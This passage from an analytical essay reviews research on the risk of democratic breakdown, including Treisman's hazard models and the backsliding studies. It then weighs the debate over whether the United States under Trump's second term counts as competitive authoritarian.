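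### How Treisman estimates the hazard

*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) turns these regularities into yearly odds of democratic failure. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), sets out the method in full. Treisman used four sets of ratings, each with its own cutoff for democracy. The first two are V-Dem's RoW types and Freedom House's Free status. The third, Polity, scores countries from −10 to +10, with democracies at 6 or above. The fourth, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, records whether a country holds competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote.

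For each year that a country was a democracy, Treisman recorded whether its democracy broke down, along with earlier conditions such as its income per head, its growth rate, how long it had been democratic, how often its democracy had failed before, and how democratic its neighbors were. The Polity version has 3,656 of these country-years and the V-Dem version has 3,229.

He then fitted a survival model, a technique that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In its basic form, the hazard after t years is:

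hazard = p × t^(p−1) × e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a predictor, such as income, and each b measures how strongly that predictor raises or lowers the risk. The number p lets the risk change over time, and the risk falls over time if p is below 1. A computer finds the values of b and p that best fit the record of which democracies failed and when. Entering a country's income, growth and history then gives its estimated hazard for the year.

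Doubling a country's income is associated with a hazard about 35 percent lower under Polity and about 20 percent lower under V-Dem. Each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a further reduction of 6 to 8 percent. Countries with longer experience of democracy have a lower hazard in all four datasets. Countries with democratic neighbors have a lower hazard under Polity and the Lexical Index, but the other two datasets show no clear effect.

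For the United States, with an income of about $55,000 a head in 2018, the estimates are very low:

| What would count as failure | Estimated hazard per year | Chance over 25 years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below 6 on Polity | 0.04% | 1% |
| Becoming an autocracy under V-Dem | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| Losing Free status at Freedom House | 0.6% | 14% |
| Failing the Lexical Index's test | 0.00002% | 0.0005% |

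Under the Polity measure, the hazard for Germany in 1932 was 115 times the American one, and the hazard for Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times the American one. Treisman calculates that the US economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise its risk to Chile's, which was itself only 11 percent. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the spread of estimates in the table justifies his caution, since the highest is 30,000 times the lowest.

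In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science website, Treisman wrote that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person or after surviving 65 years.

How well does the method predict? Treisman fitted a simple version, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, to data up to 1999, and then had it predict how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018:

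| Measure | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

Treisman concludes that recent failures are mostly what one should expect after the 1990s, when many poor countries with weak states became democracies. Three of the measures support this conclusion, but V-Dem, the main source for the claim of a worldwide wave, does not. Adding growth and several signs of fragility raises the V-Dem prediction to 46, but poverty and weak states alone explain less than half of the failures V-Dem records.

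It is also unclear whether income itself protects democracies. When Treisman adds state capacity, inequality and oil income to his main model, the effect of income is no longer statistically significant in any dataset. Rich countries nearly always have capable states, so the data can't easily separate the effects of income and state capacity. The distinction matters little for forecasts except where the two diverge, such as in a rich country whose government is dismantling its own civil service.

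Treisman also challenges a rival explanation, that democracies fail when politicians stop tolerating opponents and restraining themselves. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt have argued this about the United States. The most systematic evidence Treisman found was a study of Latin America by Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán. When he reran its analysis without Argentina and Uruguay, the effect of leaders' attitudes disappeared. In those two countries, the actors who rejected democracy included radical generals, who have no counterpart in American politics. The evidence that norms matter is therefore thin, though they may still matter.

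### Backsliding without breakdown

Treisman's hazard covers all democracies, whether or not they are in trouble. Brownlee and Miao asked what happens to those already backsliding. They used the Lexical Index to identify 235 separate periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019.

Income also has a large effect in their model. For an average democracy in the early 21st century, the estimated chance of surviving another 20 years is a little over one in three at an income of $1,000 per person, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. Since 2000 the yearly risk of a coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, while the yearly risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6 points, so democracies have been slightly safer overall.

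To identify backsliding, Brownlee and Miao looked for a net fall of at least 0.1 in V-Dem's EDI between 2000 and 2019:

| | Broke down | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Backslid first | 8 | 22 |
| Did not backslide first | 20 | 75 |

Democracy survived in 22 of the 30 cases of backsliding, or 73 percent. It broke down in the other 27 percent, compared with about 21 percent of the democracies that had not backslid, though this comparison is rough because some cells in the table count countries and others count periods of democracy. Brownlee and Miao conclude that backsliding is a weak warning of breakdown and usually not fatal. However, the table does not adjust for income. Most breakdowns happened in poor countries, where democracy can collapse with little warning, and this makes backsliding look less dangerous by comparison.

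They attribute the survivals partly to wealth and partly to party competition. An elected leader who wants to stay in power permanently has to beat rival parties and also keep supporters who never agreed to one-man rule. In 2013, Rafael Correa of Ecuador seemed well on his way to permanent power, but by 2017 he had given up on re-election and backed a successor, Lenín Moreno, who undid much of his work.

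Weyland reaches a similar conclusion by studying populists, leaders who claim to speak for the people against a corrupt elite. Among thirty populist leaders in Europe and the Americas, he found only six who had "suffocated democracy". He argues that populists need unusual luck to do so. As the Heartland Daily Podcast's *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024) summarizes his argument, left-wing populists usually succeed only with a huge revenue windfall, and right-wing ones only by resolving an acute crisis. Hugo Chávez had Venezuela's oil boom, and Bukele broke El Salvador's gangs.

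A country that has just elected a populist still faces a risk of six in thirty, or one in five, which is far higher than any in Treisman's table.

### The replies

The *Journal of Democracy* published several responses alongside Brownlee and Miao's essay. In the sharpest, *The Danger is Real* (2022), Yascha Mounk, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, accepted that income predicts stability but objected to the list of survivors. The list included Hungary, Poland, Brazil and the United States, where the leaders or movements that had caused the backsliding were still powerful. He compared counting these countries as survivors to winning by definition. If a country counts as a survivor until its democracy ends, every unfinished decline counts as evidence of resilience.

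Later events have been mixed. Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and the governing party in Poland both lost power. Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026 after sixteen years in office, as Gultasli notes in an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies. But Brownlee and Miao had also offered Trump's departure as a sign of resilience, and he returned in 2025. Mounk was right that the count came too early, but wrong that the remaining results would all be bad.

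The share of democracies that survive backsliding also depends on the measures used. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) lists 24 backsliding democracies and finds that 12 of them, or half, became electoral autocracies under RoW at some point, compared with Brownlee and Miao's 27 percent. Much of the gap comes from replacing the Lexical Index with V-Dem's stricter test of democracy. Using V-Dem's own episodes, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that only 23 percent of backsliding democracies avoided breakdown.

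Bermeo (2022), in *Questioning Backsliding*, drew attention to a finding by Boese and colleagues. They agreed that economic development makes backsliding less likely to begin, but found no sign that richer democracies were better at avoiding breakdown once it had begun. If that is right, high income is less reassuring in a country that is already declining. Bermeo also pointed out that party competition can help a would-be autocrat when it divides the opposition, and may not protect democracy at all if he rewrites the election laws before the next election.

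In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg questioned the debate's focus on breakdown, arguing that serious erosion without collapse is more likely in the United States. He also argued that alarm may help keep democracies alive. If democracies lasted partly because people feared for them and organized, their past survival is no reason to stop worrying.

In *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao replied that their critics mostly agreed with them about the endurance of rich democracies. This is partly true of Mounk. The main disagreement is over how reassuring that endurance is.

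### What a record of zero failures proves

Even if old democracies had never failed, their risk of failing could still be above zero. If the chance of breakdown each year is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without a breakdown is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent, since a higher risk would make such a record very surprising. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n.

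Skeptonomics found 1,076 country-years in which a democracy was at least 50 years old, and no breakdowns among them, in a dataset that ends in 2008. The upper bound on the risk of breakdown is therefore 3/1,076, or 0.28 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a breakdown over 25 years would be about 7 percent. The upper bound is seven times Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States.

Even this bound is too low, because the years are not independent. A financial crisis hits many countries at once, and a president who ignores the law one year is likely to do so the next. If the 1,076 years contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the bound rises to 1 percent a year, or 22 percent over 25 years. Skeptonomics gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 1 percent a year.

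Treisman's estimate of 0.04 percent for the United States depends on extrapolation. His whole Polity sample has 3,656 country-years, and even if no democracy in it had ever failed, the upper bound would still be 0.08 percent, twice his estimate. He finds that risk falls as income and age rise, and assumes that it keeps falling in the same way out to the United States, which is richer and older than almost every other case. That assumption is reasonable but largely untested. Przeworski's figure relies on much more extrapolation. Confirming odds of 1 in 1.8 million by observation alone would take more than five million elections.

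This does not show that the risk is high, since a true risk of 0.01 percent would also have produced a record with no failures. But the record only supports calling failure unlikely, not virtually impossible.

The choice of reference class matters just as much. The United States of 2026 is a rich, old democracy, and such democracies have almost never failed. It is also led by a populist who refused to accept an election defeat, and most countries with that experience are poorer and younger democracies. No past case clearly belongs to both classes, so we can't determine from history how much weight each should get.

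### Do Hungary and Mauritius break the rules?

By 2021, Treisman had changed his limits from $22,000 and 65 years to about $26,000 and 52 years. The new numbers are the highest values among past failures under several measures, leaving out foreign occupations:

| Measure | Richest democracy to fail | Oldest democracy to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years |
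| V-Dem, any democracy | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years |
| V-Dem, liberal democracy only | Poland 2016, $25,000 | Portugal 2020, 44 years |
| Freedom House, Free status | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | not calculated, as ratings begin in the 1970s |
| Lexical Index | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years |

If V-Dem is right that Hungary became an autocracy in 2018, Hungary is an exception to the $22,000 limit. Its income was also well above Argentina's in 1975. Polity and the Lexical Index still classified Hungary as a democracy, so under those measures it is not an exception. Freedom House downgraded it from Free to Partly Free, which many people would not call a breakdown. The age limit is unaffected in every case, because Hungary's democracy was only 28 years old.

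Kaufman puts the Argentine threshold at $35,966 in 2025 money and doesn't treat Hungary as an exception to it. But he gets that figure by treating the original $6,055 as 1975 dollars. Brownlee and Miao's conversion, $16,374, is better, and by that threshold Turkey is an exception, as is Hungary under V-Dem's classification.

Mauritius is poorer than Hungary but is a possible counterexample to the age limit. V-Dem classed it as an autocracy in 2023, 55 years after independence. If its democracy dates from 1968, it lasted longer than 52 years but not longer than 65. It is a weak counterexample because the autocracy classification was brief and Freedom House rated Mauritius Free throughout. Its V-Dem scores have since improved.

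The largest possible exception is the United States. Polity's coders moved it below the threshold for democracy in 2020, after more than two centuries above it. Treisman left this case out, arguing that the coders had departed from their own rules and past practice. He may well be right, though he concedes that a very rare event could have occurred. The claim that no democracy this rich or this old has ever failed under Polity therefore holds only if one rejects Polity's 2020 coding of the United States.

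The age and income limits no longer hold for liberal democracy. When Treisman wrote, V-Dem had rated the United States a liberal democracy for about 50 years, and its income was twice Poland's in 2016. Its move to electoral democracy in 2025 made it the oldest and richest liberal democracy to lose that status. Wealth and age appear to protect countries from losing democracy altogether, but they have not protected its quality in the same way.

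The income above which no democracy has failed is the income of the richest democracy to have failed so far, so each richer failure raises it. Malaysia's income replaced Argentina's as the limit, and Hungary's then replaced Malaysia's under V-Dem's classification. The evidence that failures become rarer as countries get richer is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cutoff.

### Coups and elected leaders

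Much of the historical evidence comes from a time when the military was the main threat to democracy. Coups account for 44 percent of the breakdowns under Polity and 51 percent under the Lexical Index. Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Reply to Fiscella*, call coups "quite a different animal" from the erosion of recent decades, so they limit their research to the past 25 years. A coup is hard to carry out in a rich country with a professional army, but it might not be hard to win an election there and then pack the courts.

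Treisman ran separate models for coups and for takeovers by incumbents and found that higher income goes with a lower risk of both, so the income effect does not come only from the period when coups were common. Under Polity, a doubling of income goes with a 43 percent lower risk of a coup and a 33 percent lower risk of a takeover. Under the Lexical Index, the reduction is slightly larger for takeovers than for coups. Other predictors of coups predict takeovers less well. Democratic neighbors lower the risk of coups in both datasets but make no visible difference to takeovers. Under Polity, past breakdowns multiply the risk of a coup by 12 and the risk of a takeover by only 3.5.

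The Freedom House results, which cover only the years since 1972, are less reassuring. Incumbents caused 76 percent of the failures. Higher income is again associated with a lower risk of incumbent takeover, but the estimated effect is too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Brownlee and Miao likewise found that democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975 have been safe from coups since 2000 but not entirely safe from their own leaders, with Turkey the main example. Income probably lowers the risk of executive aggrandizement, but the evidence is more limited than for coups and includes very few rich countries where an elected leader seriously tried it.

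Bermeo adds that income per head is only a proxy for the social and economic relations that tie classes and social groups to democracy, and she asks whether those relations are changing. If rich countries now have insecure work and concentrated wealth, a given income may protect democracy less than it did in 1975. This is still a hypothesis, but Treisman's model could not detect such a change until more rich democracies had failed.

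### What they have said about Trump's second term

Brownlee and Weyland both stated their positions shortly before Trump's second term began. Brownlee told the Austin Chronicle in December 2024 that he was still "bullish". He preferred a minimal definition of democracy, which requires only that several parties compete in elections. He expected "plunder and profit-making more so than autocracy", and said a third Trump term would worry him if it led to lasting one-party or one-man dominance. In an article after the 2024 election, Bellin and Weyland described the United States as a strong ship that "even an unhinged captain cannot run aground".

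Przeworski was much less sure. In his diary entry for February 11, 2025, he wrote that after 50 years of studying political regimes he could find neither a category nor a useful precedent for the situation. Trump had won a fair election and was carrying out his promises with the support of a narrow majority. Przeworski admitted to "dark premonitions" and, elsewhere in the diary, said that his statistical results did not equip him to understand what was happening. He still rejected outright the idea of a global wave of democratic decline in a later interview, ECPS's *There Is No Worldwide Crisis of Democracy*.

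Treisman has also changed his view, though by less. In 2021 his model put the yearly risk of breakdown below one in a thousand on three of his four measures, and at six in a thousand on Freedom House's. In Gultasli's interview *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he said he was sure that Trump would take the country in a more authoritarian direction if he were free to. He still saw considerable resistance, citing the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, who returned to television about a week after government pressure helped take him off the air. But he found Congress docile and some court decisions troubling, and said there had been less resistance than he had hoped. Asked whether American democracy was facing a challenge it would defeat or a long decline, he said "we have to reserve judgment".

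## The view that the United States is now competitive authoritarian

Treisman has reserved judgment on the United States, but Steven Levitsky of Harvard University and Lucan Way of the University of Toronto hold that the country stopped being a democracy during Donald Trump's second term. They say it became competitive authoritarian, meaning that its elections are still real but the government abuses state power to disadvantage its opponents. If they are right, one of the richest and oldest democracies has already broken down, and the income and age thresholds from earlier research no longer hold. Levitsky and Way are not habitual alarmists, and as recently as 2023 they were explaining why so many newer democracies had survived.

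### A concept from the 1990s

Levitsky and Way introduced the term "competitive authoritarianism" in a 2002 article about regimes that hold elections without being democratic. People in such countries see elections as the main route to power, but rulers break the rules so often that "the regime fails to meet conventional minimum standards for democracy" (reprinted in the Journal of Democracy's *What Is Competitive Authoritarianism?*).

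Many scholars in the 1990s called countries like Russia and Zambia unfinished democracies. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way objected that this label implied they were all heading toward democracy. They followed 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995, from Mexico and Peru to Malaysia, Ukraine and Zimbabwe. Some, such as Ghana and Slovakia, became democracies, but most did not.

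None of the 35 cases was a rich, long-established democracy. Levitsky and Way's *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) describes newer cases in countries with strong democratic institutions and raises the possibility that competitive authoritarianism could spread to the West. Even so, NPR (2026) reports that the term's inventors never imagined it being used for the United States.

The 2010 book separates competitive authoritarianism from its neighbors by three attributes:

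| | Democracy | Competitive authoritarianism | Full authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Almost no fraud or intimidation, and parties campaign on fairly even terms | Major candidates can usually run, but the contest is often unfree and almost always unfair | No real contest, or fraud so massive that votes hardly matter |
| Civil liberties | Violations are rare and do not seriously hinder the opposition | Critics work openly but often face harassment, lawsuits or arrest | Much of the opposition is underground or in exile |
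| Playing field | Incumbents have some advantages, but opponents can compete | Abuse of the state seriously handicaps opponents | Opponents have no workable legal route to power |

Under this scheme, a regime that fails any one of the three criteria is not a democracy, even if it counts votes honestly. Levitsky and Way classified Botswana as competitive authoritarian, although its voting and counting were reasonably clean, because the ruling party had such a large advantage in money and media.

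### When an advantage becomes unfair

Incumbents everywhere have some advantage, because they get more press coverage, hand out public money and raise funds more easily. Levitsky and Way call a playing field uneven only when the government widely abuses state institutions for partisan ends and systematically favors incumbents over the opposition, and the opposition's ability to organize and compete is seriously handicapped. They describe this as a high threshold. Members of the US Congress, for example, have large advantages over their challengers, but incumbents of both parties enjoy them, so neither party gains an unfair hold on power.

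Their examples from the 1990s are extreme. Mexico's ruling party admitted spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals combined in the 1994 election. Taiwan's ruling party, which owned businesses worth $4.5 billion, outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1.

Governments can also gain an unfair advantage by using tax, libel or corruption laws selectively against opponents, which Levitsky and Way call "legal repression." The charges may be technically correct. In 2003 the Russian government jailed Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the owner of the country's largest oil company, for tax offenses after he began to fund opposition groups. The abuse lay in choosing whom to charge, and his arrest gave other wealthy Russians a reason not to fund the opposition. Legal repression matters more to the American case than vote rigging does.

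### From a forecast to a finding

Levitsky and Way wrote in *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (*Foreign Affairs*, February 2025) that the United States was "on the cusp" of competitive authoritarianism. They predicted that democracy would probably break down during Trump's second term. They expected loyalists to replace career officials in agencies such as the Justice Department and the tax service, and the government to then use those agencies to prosecute rivals, win over businesses and protect allies.

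They also wrote that Trump would not be able to rewrite the Constitution, that most of the people he targeted would stay out of prison, and that Republicans could lose the 2028 election.

The forecast soon became a verdict. On May 11, 2025, according to Fair Observer, Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt wrote in the *New York Times* that the change had already happened. The same three set out the evidence at length in *Foreign Affairs* at the start of 2026. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, reported that much of the forecast had come true:

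| Forecast in February 2025 | Reported at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prosecutions of critics for minor offenses | Investigations, or threats of them, against dozens of public figures |
| Pressure on people who fund the Democrats | An investigation of the fundraising platform ActBlue, and a press report of plans to use the tax service against donors |
| Pressure on universities through federal money | Investigations of dozens of universities and a freeze on billions of dollars in research funds |
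| Critics withdraw to avoid trouble | Some large donors, law firms and media owners pull back |
| Elections remain competitive | Large Democratic victories in November 2025 |

They had not expected the administration to break the law so routinely. For instance, Trump froze spending that Congress had approved and imposed tariffs by declaring emergencies that, in their view, did not exist.

The forecast predicted the administration's behavior well, but it is weaker evidence for the label, because the same people made the forecast and judged whether it had come true. In February 2025 they defined breakdown as failing the standard criteria for *liberal* democracy, which is a narrower claim than the later verdict. V-Dem agrees that the United States has lost that status but still calls it an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains. Lindberg goes further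 than V-Dem's classification, and described the country as an "electoral autocracy" in an interview for Michigan Public's *Concerns over autocracy in the U.S. continue to grow* (2026).

### The evidence, and what courts and officials answered

The people the administration has prosecuted include Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and James Comey, a former FBI director. Letitia James was charged with mortgage fraud, a charge Levitsky and colleagues call petty. They argue that a determined investigator can find some infraction in almost anyone's paperwork, and that even a failed investigation hurts its target through legal bills, lost time and damage to reputation. In November 2025 a federal judge, Cameron Currie, dismissed both cases because the prosecutor who brought them had been unlawfully appointed. Her ruling did not settle whether the prosecutions were political.

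Trump has also protected his supporters by pardoning nearly everyone involved in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, including people convicted of assaulting police officers. Levitsky and colleagues interpret the pardons as a signal that he would tolerate violence on his behalf.

**Law firms.** Trump in effect barred the government from hiring several large firms with Democratic ties, suspended their lawyers' security clearances and threatened their clients' government contracts. One of them, Perkins Coie, sued, and Judge Beryl Howell struck down the order against it in May 2025. The threats still seem to have deterred other firms from challenging the administration. Levitsky and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* count of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders, in which large top-tier firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75 percent of cases in his first term but only 15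 percent in 2025. This is one of the few pieces of quantitative evidence of intimidation, though part of the drop could reflect more lawsuits than the big firms could take on.

The administration froze research money for universities and pressed for the removal of several university leaders. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that it had illegally cut off funds to Harvard. Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, defends the purpose of the pressure on universities and news organizations, which he sees as an attempt to correct liberal bias. He told Michigan Public that the administration had raised "legitimate objections", but that these did not justify some of its methods.

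**Media.** In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the head of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened ABC's parent company, Disney, over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, saying, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." Kimmel was soon back on the air and still mocks Trump. Levitsky and colleagues worry more about media ownership than about such threats. The commission approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to a company controlled by the pro-Trump Ellison family, and CBS then moved to the right.

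Self-censorship is harder to establish. Levitsky and colleagues admit that no one can measure it fully, since the public never learns which stories an editor dropped. Some of their examples have other possible explanations. CBS gave financial reasons for canceling Stephen Colbert's show, and a newspaper owner may change an editorial line because his own views have changed. Direct testimony is more convincing. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, said "We are all afraid", and Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest donors, said he had cut back his giving and criticism because he feared retribution.

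**Redistricting.** States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump and his allies urged Republican states to do it early. Texas adopted a map designed to give Republicans up to five more seats, and California's voters approved one designed to give Democrats about as many. Levitsky and Way say this nationwide gerrymandering has helped skew competition. Weyland told Michigan Public that Trump "got barely anything" from it. If the two parties' gains roughly cancel out, the new maps will make many districts less competitive without giving either party a lasting hold on Congress. The 2010 book's reasoning about congressional incumbents implies that this outcome would be bad for democracy but not authoritarian.

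### Scoring the United States

Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, judged the country by the same eleven criteria they had used for the 35 regimes. They found it comparable to Hungary under Viktor Orbán and far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. The criteria put the book's definition into a form that researchers can apply country by country. Grouping the evidence under its three attributes gives a rough idea of where the American case is strong:

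| Attribute | Evidence of failure | Evidence of health |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Early redistricting at the president's urging | Opposition candidates run freely and won widely in 2025 |
| Civil liberties | Investigations of critics, threats to broadcasters, orders against law firms | Critics publish, sue and protest openly, and judges have blocked some of the measures |
| Playing field | Loyalists run the Justice Department and the FBI, and some donors and media owners have pulled back | The opposition is rich, united and competitive |

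Elections are the weakest part of the case. Levitsky and Way agree that American elections are real, and most of their concerns about voting are about the future.

The playing field is harder to judge. The administration has clearly used state institutions for partisan ends, which is one of the book's three conditions. Another is that the opposition must be seriously handicapped, but Levitsky and colleagues themselves call the Democratic Party "well organized, well financed, and electorally viable". They also report that Republicans had a marked fundraising advantage before the 2026 midterms, partly because frightened donors held back, but it was far smaller than 13 to 1.

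Levitsky's description of the threshold also seems to have softened. In 2010 he and Way wrote of a field "heavily skewed" toward incumbents. *Steve Levitsky on the slide into "competitive authoritarianism"* (Rupar and Benson, 2026) quotes him as asking whether people have begun to change their behavior so that the field "starts to tilt". He saw "a modest tilt" in the United States, which would not have met the 2010 standard.

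The argument from civil liberties is stronger. Repeated investigations of the president's critics closely fit the book's account of legal repression, and a regime needs to fail on only one attribute to count as competitive authoritarian. By the book's standard, however, violations must be frequent and must seriously hinder the opposition's ability to challenge the government. The violations are frequent, but how much they have hindered the Democrats is disputed, and Levitsky concedes that the United States is "obviously a borderline case" about which "smart people will disagree".

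### The comparison with Hungary

The resemblance to Hungary is mainly in the government's methods. After taking office in 2010, Orbán removed job protections for public employees, fired thousands of them and hired members of his party. Levitsky and colleagues see the same pattern at the Justice Department and the FBI. They also see a parallel in the media. Orbán's government used its control of licenses and contracts to persuade the owner of Origo, Hungary's most-read news site, to fire its editor and later sell the site. The buyer had ties to Orbán, and Origo stopped criticizing the government. Orbán's allies came to own more than 500 news outlets.

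The sale of Paramount looks like an early step of the same kind, but on a much smaller scale. The United States still has many large news organizations that report critically on Trump. There has also been nothing in the United States like a trick from Hungary's 2014 election that Kim Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, described to Michigan Public. The government told Hungarians in the United Kingdom, most of whom opposed Orbán, to vote at one place and then moved the polling station on election day.

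Levitsky and colleagues argue that democracy declined faster and further in Trump's first year back in office than in the first year under Orbán, Chávez, Erdoğan or Modi. That can be true even if the United States remains more democratic than Hungary became, because the United States started from a higher level and Orbán had sixteen years in power.

The main ratings also differ on whether Hungary was still a democracy by 2018, which weakens the comparison. Someone who thinks Orbán's Hungary was a badly damaged democracy can accept that the United States resembles it and still reject the label "competitive authoritarian" for both.

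### Why they expect the regime to fail

Levitsky and Way think the new regime is unlikely to last. Levitsky and colleagues say that American judges are more independent than those in any other competitive authoritarian country, and that the armed forces are highly professional. State governors have their own power and voters. Unlike the United States, Hungary had no federal system, second chamber or midterm elections.

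Private wealth is another obstacle. The United States has hundreds of billionaires, dozens of law firms with revenue of at least $1 billion a year and more than 1,700 private universities and colleges. The government cannot easily buy or frighten all of them. Scholars usually give a similar explanation for why rich democracies survive, but Levitsky and Way use it to explain how one they think has already failed could recover. The retreat of the big law firms, however, shows that organizations with great resources may decide not to use them.

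Trump is also much less popular than the leaders who did the most damage to democracy elsewhere. Bukele, Chávez, Putin and Peru's Alberto Fujimori all had approval ratings above 80 percent when they seized extra powers, while Trump's was in the low 40s at the start of 2026. Less popular leaders, such as Bolsonaro in Brazil and Yoon Suk-yeol in South Korea, often fail when they try to seize such powers.

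Levitsky and colleagues do not expect the United States to return to stable democracy in the next decade unless the Republican Party changes radically. Their most optimistic scenario without that change is that the country moves back and forth between poorly working democracy and unstable competitive authoritarianism, depending on who wins elections, as Ukraine did in the 1990s and early 2000s. Such a country would be hard to place in statistics that count each democracy as either surviving or broken down.

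### The case that the United States is still a democracy

*Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?* (American Affairs, 2025) offers the most detailed rebuttal. It accepts the concept of competitive authoritarianism and praises the research behind it, but accuses Levitsky and Way of "conceptual stretching", the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's term for loosening a concept's meaning to fit new cases. The article points out that in Milošević's Serbia and Chávez's Venezuela, parliament and the courts were thoroughly compliant and the government pressed state employees to vote for it. It finds nothing comparable in the United States.

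The critics also argue that what Levitsky and Way forecast "is, in fact, democracy." Levitsky and Way had predicted that independent judges, the states and the military would constrain Trump, and that Republicans could lose in 2028.

This exchange reflects an old disagreement about whether real uncertainty over who will win is enough to make a country democratic. Przeworski once defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. Levitsky and Way reject that test because rulers sometimes lose unfair elections too. In 1975 and 1976, Indira Gandhi's government in India arrested more than 110,000 critics and activists. Many opposition leaders were still in prison when she called an election in January 1977, which she lost. Her defeat strongly supports the point that an opposition victory doesn't prove an election was fair, but showing that electoral competition in the United States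 is unfair requires separate evidence.

Events have weakened parts of the critics' case since they made it in June 2025. They listed three things that authoritarian governments do to manage elections: take control of election commissions and vote counting, change the electoral system through means such as widespread gerrymandering, and win over legislators, governors and mayors. The redistricting campaign began soon afterward. They also cited the many lawsuits by "well-funded legal teams", before the figures on the large firms' retreat were known. But the states still run elections, and Democrats still govern many of them.

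Their argument about the civil service has held up better in some agencies than in others. They argue that authoritarian rulers rarely destroy their own bureaucracies because they want to use them. They think Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign is better understood as state reform or as "state capture", in which private interests use government for their own benefit. They add that a ruler who wanted to indoctrinate people would be unlikely to try to abolish the Department of Education. This reasoning is persuasive about mass layoffs, but it doesn't explain the appointment of Trump's personal lawyers to posts in the Justice Department.

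Weyland raised a more recent objection in February 2026, when he told Michigan Public that Trump had been like a "steamroller" in his first months back but had since met real resistance. He cited Kimmel's return, the meager gains from redistricting and the public anger after federal agents shot two US citizens in Minneapolis. He expected that anger to limit such tactics in future. Soon afterward, the administration's border chief announced that the immigration operation in Minnesota was ending.

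Both sides can cite court rulings. The Supreme Court has ruled that lower courts may not block a policy nationwide, and it has let many of Trump's measures take effect while lawsuits continue. It has also ruled against him, most notably on tariffs. That decision supports both Levitsky and colleagues' claim that he was exceeding his powers and the critics' claim that judges can still stop him.

A different objection is that earlier presidents did similar things. The critics in American Affairs see persistent rights violations and one-party dominance under Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and also cite Roosevelt's plan to pack the Supreme Court. American democracy survived both presidencies. Levitsky and colleagues acknowledge a long history of abuse, including Richard Nixon's spying on his rivals, but say it largely ended with the reforms of the 1970s. They note that the Justice Department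 investigated politicians of both parties under George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and that under Biden it prosecuted the president's son.

Many Republicans would reply that Biden's Justice Department also prosecuted Trump. Levitsky and colleagues answer that it hesitated and acted only after Congress had uncovered overwhelming evidence. Readers will disagree about that. The older precedents are weaker evidence than the critics suggest, because Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting under Roosevelt and his immediate successors, so the United States of that period would fail any modern test of democracy. The precedents do show that the country can recover from serious abuses, which Levitsky and Way also believe.

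Kaufman takes a middle position in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*. He treats competitive authoritarianism as a possibility to take very seriously but that faces important obstacles, rather than as something that has already happened.

### What would change the argument

Competitive authoritarian governments can lose elections, so an opposition victory, in the November 2026 midterms or later, would not show that Levitsky and Way were wrong. Their claim needs another test, and Levitsky's emphasis on behavior suggests one. If, while Trump was still in office, large law firms went back to suing the administration, Democratic donors gave as freely as before and broadcasters stopped worrying about regulators, it would be hard to maintain that fear was putting the opposition at a disadvantage. Good evidence that most of the firms and media companies had changed course for commercial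 reasons would also count against the claim.

Those who reject the label have made claims that are easier to check. Weyland said that if Trump had seriously skewed future House elections, it "would've gone to the core of democracy". Open defiance of a Supreme Court ruling, the exclusion of a major candidate, a federal takeover of vote counting or the use of federal agents to frighten voters would also count heavily against their view. In February 2026 Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, proposed sending immigration officers to polling places, which federal law forbids. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said she had never heard the president discuss such a plan. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, considered even the suggestion a substantial threat, because the United States cannot simply rerun an election spoiled by intimidation.

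## Whether expert ratings record real decline or growing pessimism

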